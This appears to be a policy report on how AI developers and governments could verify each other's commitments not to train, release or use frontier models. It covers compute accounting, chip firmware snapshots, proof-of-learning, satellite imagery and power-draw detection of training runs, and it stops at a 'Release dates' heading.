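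- Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. More thorough laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
- Some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models may be impossible without help from governments or other companies, and governments had been slow to act.

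The difficulty with tests also affects agreements between rivals. If a company with full access to its own model cannot tell whether the model has crossed a line, a competitor with a copy of the results is unlikely to do better. Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold under the old policy, because doing so could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause.

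The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them. It now starts from looser ones and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but concluded that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

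Anthropic replaced the pledge with something close to its half of a mutual commitment. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their protection and delay its own work until it can. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as the lead lasts. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In practice, then, how much it has promised depends on what its rivals can prove to it.

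None of this was cheating, since a company can revise its own policy. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it, and the company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. A rival that had delayed a training run in exchange for such a promise may therefore get no warning before the promise ends. A shared commitment would need a notice period at least as long as the other developers take to restart their own work. Otherwise, a company could get most of the benefit of cheating by withdrawing at the right moment.

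### What the law requires developers to publish or file

Legislators have turned part of this voluntary practice into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk, as quoted by METR. The duty to comply is important because it requires a company to follow a policy it wrote itself. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

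SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Few other rules apply to models before release, but the summaries go to the state and not to the public, so rivals learn only that developers must submit them.

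New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same text. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories write a framework and send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. They also have to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, which is close to what Anthropic stopped promising in March 2025.

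| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 days for severe damage to critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

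The deadlines and the American fines are as Zhang and colleagues report them, and the European fine is in the AI Act itself.

These duties do not necessarily apply to the promises that rivals care about. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A rival would have to check which document contains a promise before concluding that the law requires the company to keep it. A company that must obey its own framework also has a reason to word it vaguely, and the frameworks were already vague before the law applied.

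### Does a false statement have legal consequences?

False claims of compliance can now bring penalties in both California and the EU. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect or misleading information. These fines work like the forfeited deposit in the earlier calculation, but SB 53's million dollars is probably too little to deter a company that expects a secret training run to put it ahead. The investigation may be a greater deterrent, because the state's lawyers could demand internal records.

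The main possible enforcer of other pledges in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in general. The agency considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. On one view, a company that advertises a safety pledge while breaking it fits that description, even if the pledge was voluntary. The argument is plausible for a specific promise, such as running a certain test before every release. It is weaker for a promise to "advance AI safety research", which almost any activity would satisfy. It is weaker still if the company announces that it is withdrawing a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did in 2026.

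Even a strong case would do little for a competitor, because the Commission acts for customers, chooses its own cases and usually brings them too late to help a rival that had relied on the promise. None of the reporting laws requires a developer to list all its training runs, so a company could file every document accurately and on time without mentioning a run it had promised not to start.

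## How could a developer show that it did not train, release or use a model?

Even if a law made developers list every training run, rivals would still wonder whether the list was complete. A developer can prove that it did a run by producing the log, the data and the finished model, but no log proves that it did nothing else. To prove that, it would have to account for every machine that could have done the work and show that each one was idle or doing something permitted.

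How much of its chip use a developer must account for depends on what it promised. Suppose it has a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Over a 90-day quarter it has 90 million chip-days available. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.2 million of them at full speed, or 1.3 percent, so a developer that accounted for 98 percent of its chip use could still have done a forbidden run with the rest. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, it could leave almost 13 percent unexplained. Better training methods shrink this tolerable gap. If developers learn to reach the same ability with a third of the compute, a limit meant to hold back that ability has to fall by two thirds, and the gap shrinks in proportion.

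Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this approach compute accounting. The developer keeps a registry of what its chips did, an outsider checks the entries, and the developer then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The work has three steps:

1. The developer declares all the chips it owns or rents.
2. Someone independent checks what those chips did.
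3. Someone looks for chips that the developer did not declare.

Counting the declared chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if data-centre owners let them in and allowed them to install cameras that would catch anyone moving the chips.

The search for undeclared chips would take longer to set up. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that fewer than two dozen plants could then make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so governments could record each chip as it left the plant and keep a directory of owners. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, and governments may be unable to find many of them. Rival companies could not build such a directory by themselves, though they could ask chip makers and cloud providers to confirm what each company had bought or rented. Satellite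 images and power use may also reveal a hidden data centre.

Most of the technical research is about the step in between, checking what the declared chips did.

### Snapshots on the chip

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the training program splits the weights across many chips and updates them all after each step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip at random moments and copies the piece of the model in its memory to the developer's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ for any other data, and stores it where the developer cannot alter it.

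Later, an inspector picks some of the developer's chips at random, reads their hashes and looks for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer must provide the training history behind it: the settings, the data in the order they were used, and copies of the model saved during training. The inspector then checks that this history leads to the weights that were on the chip. If it does, the inspector can work out how much compute the run used and test the resulting model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would rather limit what models can do than cap compute. Checking compliance with such limits would require those tests, because measuring compute doesn't show what a model can do.

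The inspector doesn't need to examine many chips. Imagine that the developer with a million chips breaks its promise and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Snapshots from the first half of the run are not incriminating, because an honest developer could have stopped there. The second half keeps about 11,600 chips busy for 100 days, or 1.16 percent of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, 95 percent of those chips will have taken at least one in the past 30 days. A chip picked at random therefore has about a 1.1 percent chance of holding evidence, and the chance of finding some among n chips is

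1 − (1 − 0.011)^n.

Checking about 210 chips over the 100 days gives a 90 percent chance of detection. About 100 chips are enough for the 67 percent chance needed to deter cheating in a race near its end. Shavit estimated that if there were ten million chips in the world, about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere within a month of its end, also with 90 percent probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

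The chips are the harder part. Manufacturers can enforce rules through firmware, as Nvidia did to limit cryptocurrency mining on its products, but Shavit's design leaves several parts as open problems. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to look for physical damage. Older chips may lack the necessary security features.

Data centres also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell that work apart from training, so he would exempt some chips from monitoring. This brings back the problem of completeness, because a developer could train a model on the exempt chips. If the developer in the example exempted 2 percent of its chips, those 20,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

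Scher and Thiergart see promise in a separate secure processor next to each chip, which could save the snapshots and control which other chips that chip communicates with. They estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to chips already in use.

### Checking a training history

An inspector could check a training history by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original. It also would not give exactly the same weights, because small hardware errors accumulate. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, avoids both problems. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. The inspector picks a few of these intervals, repeats only the training within them, and accepts the history if the results are close enough to the saved copies.

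If a checker repeats 20 of the 1,000 intervals in a training history, it uses about 2 percent of the original compute. It has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one false interval if a tenth of them are false, but only an 18 percent chance if one in a hundred is. The method is much better at catching extensive fabrication than a small alteration.

Jia and colleagues wanted to help developers prove that they owned a model, so they designed their check against a thief who had never seen the training. Later researchers still forged training histories that passed it, and Shavit describes the field as relying on rules of thumb without proofs of security. Promises between rivals are harder to verify because the possible forger is the developer itself, which knows the true history and might spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training run. Shavit defined the stronger guarantee this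 requires, proof-of-training-transcript, but left others to work out how to achieve it. A related idea, proof-of-training-data, is any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a given set of weights.

Shavit suggests several ways to make forgery harder:

- The developer commits to its settings and data before training starts by having the chip record a hash of them. It cannot then fit a false history to the snapshots, because it doesn't yet know what they will contain. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes into existence only during training.
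- Every run starts from random weights that the checker can reproduce. This stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones. Developers that refine an existing model could not follow this rule literally, so they would probably have to submit the history of the earlier run too.
- The inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger cannot prepare for them.

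Checking a history also takes storage, since each saved copy of a large model may fill terabytes, and some computing capacity that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call a shared data centre of this kind "a tall order". Shavit thinks developers would accept an extra cost of 1 percent much more easily than one of 20 percent, but nobody can say what the cost will be until there is a working method.

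Companies could start practising now. Shavit proposes that they publish hashes of the histories of their large training runs and help each other check them. He adds that this would not prove that a company had trained nothing else. The company's other computing would still need checking.

### Clusters that can run models but not train them

A developer could avoid much of this checking by making some of its chips unsuitable for training. Chips have to exchange updates to the whole model repeatedly during training, while a group of chips running inference only has to receive questions and send back answers. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

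Training a model across several groups of chips requires much faster connections between them than generating text does. A group that produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at 4 bytes each, needs an outside connection of 4 megabytes a second. One update to a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes. Sending it over that connection would take almost six days, and a training run has to send updates many thousands of times.

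Limits on memory rely on a similar difference between training and inference. A common training method stores about four numbers for every weight, while inference needs only one. But inference also uses memory to keep track of long conversations, so the limit would make the chips worse at the inference they are allowed to do. The limit would also do little unless the connections between chips were slow too, since a developer could otherwise spread the model over more chips.

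An inspector could check that the connections are slow by looking at the cables and monitoring the site, without seeing the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build such clusters with minor changes to existing technology. The developer would lose the freedom to switch chips between customers and training. The margin needs regular review because researchers are finding ways to train models across distant sites with much less traffic. If they cut traffic a thousandfold, the six days in the example would become eight minutes.

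The restriction does little to stop a developer from using a forbidden model once it is trained. Internal use is inference, so staff could run that model on these chips as easily as a permitted one. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning also goes into running the model on practice tasks, which a developer could do on an inference cluster while updating the weights elsewhere.

### How soon any of this could work

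In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before they could be used.

Both reports plan for the hardest case, in which governments with skilled hackers try to cheat. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers can train large models across many small sites at little extra cost. Two American companies would be easier to check, because they answer to courts and, if they rent their chips, the cloud provider has its own billing records. Scher and Thiergart also stress that access can often replace technology, so a developer willing to let inspectors into its buildings would not have to wait for new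 chips. Verification over the next few years therefore depends mostly on how much access rivals would grant.

### Not releasing, not training and not using

A promise not to release a model is the easiest to check because customers would know about a release. On 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Competitors can see whether the model is on sale. They would find it harder to notice if OpenAI gave it to a few selected customers, though the more customers had it, the more likely one would be to talk. They also couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had used the withheld model to produce training data for a model that it did release. Rivals that care about this use would have to include it in the promise.

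A promise not to train depends on the compute account. A promise not to use a model internally is harder still, because it leaves almost no trace outside the company and the activity can be small. Researchers who consult a forbidden model for an afternoon use far too little compute to show up as a gap in the account. A checker would need records from inside the company:

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
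|---|---|---|
| Access log for the weights | Who loaded or copied the model, and when | Copies made outside the logged system |
| Job records from the cluster | Which programs ran the model, and for how long | What the work was for |
| Snapshots of chip memory | Which model a chip was running | What staff asked it to do |
| Questions and answers | The purpose of the work | Work that staff describe misleadingly |
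| Interviews with staff | Whether a team used the model in its research | Use that the interviewees did not know about |

These records are most useful together. Shavit suggests that snapshots could work for inference much as they would for training, and they would help a checker notice entries missing from the job records. Interviews could then establish what the work was for. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims, partly because both have long been used in other fields.

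The records would be more complete if the model could run in only one place. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, and close monitoring of what happens there. Similarly, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic already trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted clusters to stop hackers from stealing them. If the weights really cannot leave, the logs of those clusters would cover nearly all use of the model.

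So far Anthropic does not seem to use such logs to prove anything to outsiders. Its 14-day trial is a promise about internal use, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days, logging which jobs used the new model or publishing the log. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin that the company's compliance framework also contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, California's law would not require Anthropic to keep a promise like this.

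Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic mentioned it. The word "full" suggests that some staff could already use the model, and a rival would have to know how many to verify the delay.

### What could a rival have confirmed in 2026?

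OpenAI gave details of a two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). A rival could have confirmed almost none of it, because two weeks is too short to stand out in the timing of releases and OpenAI could have used its chips for other work during the pause.

Shavit's firmware would have helped even with such a short pause. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 75 percent chance of taking at least one in two weeks, so a few hundred chips would probably have been enough to catch a large run that continued. Without any special hardware, OpenAI could also have published a hash of the half-trained model on the day it stopped. An inspector could later have checked that the finished model's history passed through that point, and whether OpenAI had enough compute after the pause to do the rest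 of the training. But only the full compute account could have shown that OpenAI had not trained a copy in the meantime.

The September pause would have been harder to check because it covered only OpenAI's "most capable models". Work on other models could continue, perhaps on the same chips, so an inspector would have needed a list of the covered models as well as a record of every job.

A rival had slightly better evidence of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and Tech Trenches points out that the company's filing for investors, dated 26 October, mentioned a decision to delay pre-training of a new model "for more than a month" five weeks before Amodei's essay. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. But the filing and the essay both come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company saw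 the original November date.

Full access to Anthropic's chips would not have revealed that date either, because chip records can show that no large run started in November but not that one would otherwise have started. An inspector would have to look for the old schedule in planning documents and ask the staff who worked to it. Mathur reports that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, had moved to safety and security projects. They would know what work they had been about to do.

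However, a rival that had also agreed to wait would want to know that Anthropic will start no large pre-training run before a certain date, and would not care much about Anthropic's old plans. Anthropic has not named a date. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

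The promise would be much easier to check if it committed Anthropic to starting no pre-training run intended to exceed 10^26 FLOP before 15 January. For the imagined developer with a million chips, a run of that size would take 2.8 percent of six weeks' capacity, so an account covering 98 percent of that capacity would rule out a finished run, but not one that had only just begun. To catch runs early, Shavit proposes setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the limit and sampling chips continuously, which means more inspections.

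A person with access to the job records could do the same work without any new hardware. METR studied Anthropic's pace of development inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, so it left just before the month in which pre-training was due to start. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. If one of them could read the cluster's job records every week until January, and were free to tell a rival whether a large pre-training run had started, the rival would learn most of what it needed.

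## Can a large training run be detected from outside?

A rival with nobody inside the company would have to look for what a large training run needs: tens of thousands of chips, the electricity to run them, equipment to remove the heat, fast links between the chips, and weeks or months of time. Outsiders can find traces of all of these, but the traces rarely show what the chips are being used for.

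| A large run needs | Traces outsiders can find | What the traces don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers' financial reports, company filings | Who uses the chips, and where |
| Power | Substations, gas turbines, permits, utilities' statements | What the electricity is for |
| Cooling | Chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, heat in thermal images | Which kind of work produces the heat |
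| Fast links | Data halls close together | Whether cables connect them |
| Time | Months of continuous operation | Whether the chips did one job or thousands |

### How large is a large run?

Analysts often measure computing capacity in units of one chip, the Nvidia H100. It performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and a training run might get 35 percent of that. A cluster of 100,000 then does

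10^5 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second.

A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days and 5 × 10^26 in about 165. It draws roughly 150 megawatts (MW), judging by Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Colossus has 200,000 chips and a capacity of about 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

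These times may be too long. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation tracks data centres, puts the H100's peak speed at almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second with the low-precision numbers that most frontier runs seem to use. At 35 percent of that speed, the smaller run would take about 17 days.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found buildings of a design they recognised from an Amazon site in Indiana. Outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

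The cooling units also indicate the site's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch's estimate has three steps:

1. It counts the cooling units and their fans, and works out how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
2. It divides by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which gives the power available to the computers.
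3. It divides by the power that each chip and its share of the server need, which gives the number of chips. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers the type from what the owner had bought about three months earlier.

At a Google building in Omaha, the first step gave 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers with two fans each. The building's permit lists a cooling water flow that implies about 212 MW. Estimates for other sites match less closely, and Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch can also misidentify the equipment. It first estimated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size, and later learned that it had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

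The last step, estimating computing capacity from power, can add a larger error. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, at 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a Chinese site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. A rival that knew a site's power but guessed the wrong chip could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

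Epoch estimates that the 99 sites in its database hold about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 78 percent. Sites under 100 MW are easier to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

Satellite and aerial images can reveal when a data centre doesn't match what its builder has announced or has permission for. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. FAS found that the foundations were unfinished in an image from earlier that month, although the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus when xAI had permission for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Commercial satellite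 images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which any frontier developer could afford.

Developers could probably check from outside whether a rival is keeping a promise not to build a new data centre. FAS says a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so rivals would have plenty of warning. It is much less optimistic about monitoring a finished site, where the only visible sign of activity may be cars in the car park. Epoch also uses thermal images from drones, which help to show when a site has started operating. But chips also get hot when they answer customers' questions, so heat alone doesn't show that a site is training a model.

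### A run inside a busy fleet

Suppose a developer has a million H100-class chips serving customers and moves 5 percent of them to a training run it has promised not to do. Those 50,000 chips perform 1.75 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 66 days. They draw about 75 MW of the fleet's 1,500 MW.

No outside estimate of power use is precise enough to reveal the run. Epoch reports that data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For this fleet, that range spans 300 MW, four times what the run needs. The run also might not change the total much, since the same chips would otherwise have been serving customers.

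Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training is a real example of the same problem. According to Epoch, Amazon owns a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic and has the capacity of 818,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, it could do 10^26 FLOP in about four days. A competitor can see that the site exists and is growing, but satellite images would not show whether Anthropic did such a run there during the delay.

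Outside estimates are better at ruling out training runs that a site is too small to do. The Huawei site would need more than 400 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. Even if the site were twice as large as Epoch estimates and its chips twice as productive, it would need about 100 days, so a rival could be fairly confident that the site had not done such a run within a quarter. This method works for small developers and single sites, but the largest companies have too much capacity for it to rule out much.

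### Can power draw show that chips are training?

Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Training on the same chips adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

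Researchers tested whether training can be detected from the readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from some of the runs then classified the others as training or not, with 98.2 percent accuracy.

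That is impressive for one chip but less so for a fleet, because the program misclassified other work as training in about 3 percent of its samples. In the fleet above, it would flag almost all of the 50,000 chips that were training and, at any moment, about 29,000 of the 950,000 that were not. Repeated readings would remove some of these false alarms, unless the program misclassified the same work each time. The developer also controls the software that reports the readings, so a distrustful rival would need chips that protect the readings from tampering.

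An inspector could avoid relying on the chip's own readings by bringing a sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other types of work. Their program correctly distinguished training, inference and non-AI work 97 percent of the time, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power while the chip updated the model's weights.

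Both programs learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead taught a program only what permitted work looks like and had it flag everything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the prohibited training samples. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, an inspector monitoring 100 chips doing permitted work would get about 11 false alarms an hour. A prohibited training run would probably still stand out, because many chips would trigger alarms at once. The method also depends on complete recordings of the permitted work, which the developer would have to supply.

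These probes go on cables inside the data centre, so no rival could use them without the developer's consent. A less intrusive option is one meter for the whole building. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute and then all exchange results, about once a second. Power falls by roughly 30 percent during each exchange, which gives the building's power use a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because customers' requests arrive at random.

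Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter could pick up this rhythm even if it drifts (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). Their program cuts five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in each piece, and looks for one strong frequency that changes only slowly. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods without one. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because the detection rate fell to 33 percent with only one.

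A 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that complied. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's evidence into one test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

However, these results all come from simulated power data, because companies keep measurements of whole data centres private. The training simulation relies on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some permitted work, including large batches of model tests and servers that only process customers' prompts, may also have a rhythm like training, and a chip's power controls can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector could keep a list of known false signals for each site, as physicists do when they search for gravitational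 waves.

The detectors in all four studies also caught most training that the researchers had tried to disguise, although Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases. Where researchers measured the effect of disguise on training, it usually made training slower or less efficient.

A meter of this kind would be better for verifying a complete ban on training than a limit on its size, because it would also detect smaller runs that the agreement allowed and couldn't easily show how much compute each one used. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, so a meter at its data centres might have detected training throughout without showing whether the company had kept its commitment.

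The electricity supplier is probably the outsider best placed to see the regular swings in power use that training causes. Grid operators already have to deal with these swings, so some of them may have useful measurements. A supplier would still need a reason to share a customer's data with that customer's rivals.

Network traffic may give similar evidence, since training moves far more data between groups of chips than inference does. Rahman and Tajdari's program recognised at least 99.6 percent of training on groups of up to eight chips, and they attribute this partly to the traffic between the chips. But the largest group they tested was tiny compared with a frontier cluster, and an inspector would again need access to the building or the chips.

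### Training across several sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that a company breaking an agreement might combine many sites of about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, as many as the cluster above, and could also reach 10^26 FLOP in 33 days if splitting the work didn't slow training. Each site would draw about 7.5 MW. FAS puts the threshold for a large data centre at about 50 to 100 MW and notes that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities. A rival looking at satellite images would probably miss most of these sites.

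The electrical evidence might be more reliable. If the chips at a small site are fully occupied with their share of the run, a meter there should record much the same rhythm in power use as one at a large building. But the inspector would first need to know about the site, so Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings.

Companies now have little reason to split their runs in this way. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres unless an agreement forbids them. So the public evidence could become less useful once developers sign a deal that depends on it.

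### What developers disclose about compute

The law already makes developers disclose some of this information, though mainly to governments. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The cluster of 100,000 chips would pass that threshold in a little over three days. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The EU's AI Office can also ask how much compute the training used and how long it took. The Commission must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets, so a rival may learn that a model is over the threshold without learning by how much.

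California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning towards it. The threshold determines which developers have to follow the law, but it does not require them to report the size of each run.

According to Rahman and Tajdari, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report to the federal government on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on their cybersecurity and risk management. The order did not entitle competitors to see these reports.

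Cloud providers know more than regulators do about their customers' computing use. A provider keeps billing records and controls the machines, so it could run a program like Rahman and Tajdari's without relying on readings from the customer. Rahman and Tajdari cite proposals for cloud companies to act as record keepers for AI rules. But if a developer rents from several providers, each sees only part of the developer's computing use, and outsiders often don't know which developer uses which site. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, sells cloud computing and develops frontier models, so a rival developer might not want Google to do the checking.

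Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, but not necessarily who uses them now. Public totals are estimates. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its chips without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would require sellers to identify their buyers. Even if suppliers told an American developer's rivals how many chips it has, the rivals would not learn from this what it does with them.

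### Is compute still the right thing to measure?

Even a perfect measurement of training compute could mislead a rival about how capable a model is. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. If so, a rival that ranked the two by compute would have wrongly judged GPT-4.5 the more capable. Any compute limit that allowed GPT-4.5 would also have allowed GPT-5, even if the limit was meant to slow the growth of capabilities.

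A fixed limit also becomes easier to reach as data centres grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. If that continues, a run that takes the largest site 33 days now would take about 10 days a year from now. If better methods also halved the compute needed for the same ability, it would take about five days. Rivals would then have less time to notice an equally important run.

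It is also becoming less clear which compute to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Models increasingly gain ability from the compute they use while answering, and fine-tuning that takes little compute can improve them further after the main run. A company could therefore keep its promise about training and still have a much more capable system.

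The best argument for measuring compute is that the alternatives are harder to observe. Harack and colleagues note that chips are physical objects, so it is easier to place verifiable controls on them than on data or algorithms. But developers would have to keep lowering a compute limit as methods improve, and a hidden training run can reach a lower limit sooner. The 50,000 chips hidden in the larger fleet would take 66 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than a week to reach 10^25.

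## What can a rival learn from public traces?

Measurements of buildings and electricity show at best how much computing a developer could do. To find out what it is working on, a rival can look at the people it hires, the papers it publishes, the products it sells and whatever reaches the press or the courts.

Job adverts are the easiest of these to collect. If a developer advertises for engineers to run pre-training across several data centres, it probably plans such runs. But an advert shows only a plan, often months before anyone acts on it, and a company can move its existing staff without advertising. Mathur reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work. That move was better evidence of a delay than any advert, and rivals could not have seen it in the company's vacancies.

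A rival can also learn from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The same inference is harder in AI because withholding research has become normal. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. A company that stops publishing on a topic now may have found something valuable, lost interest or moved the researchers to other work.

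### Release dates

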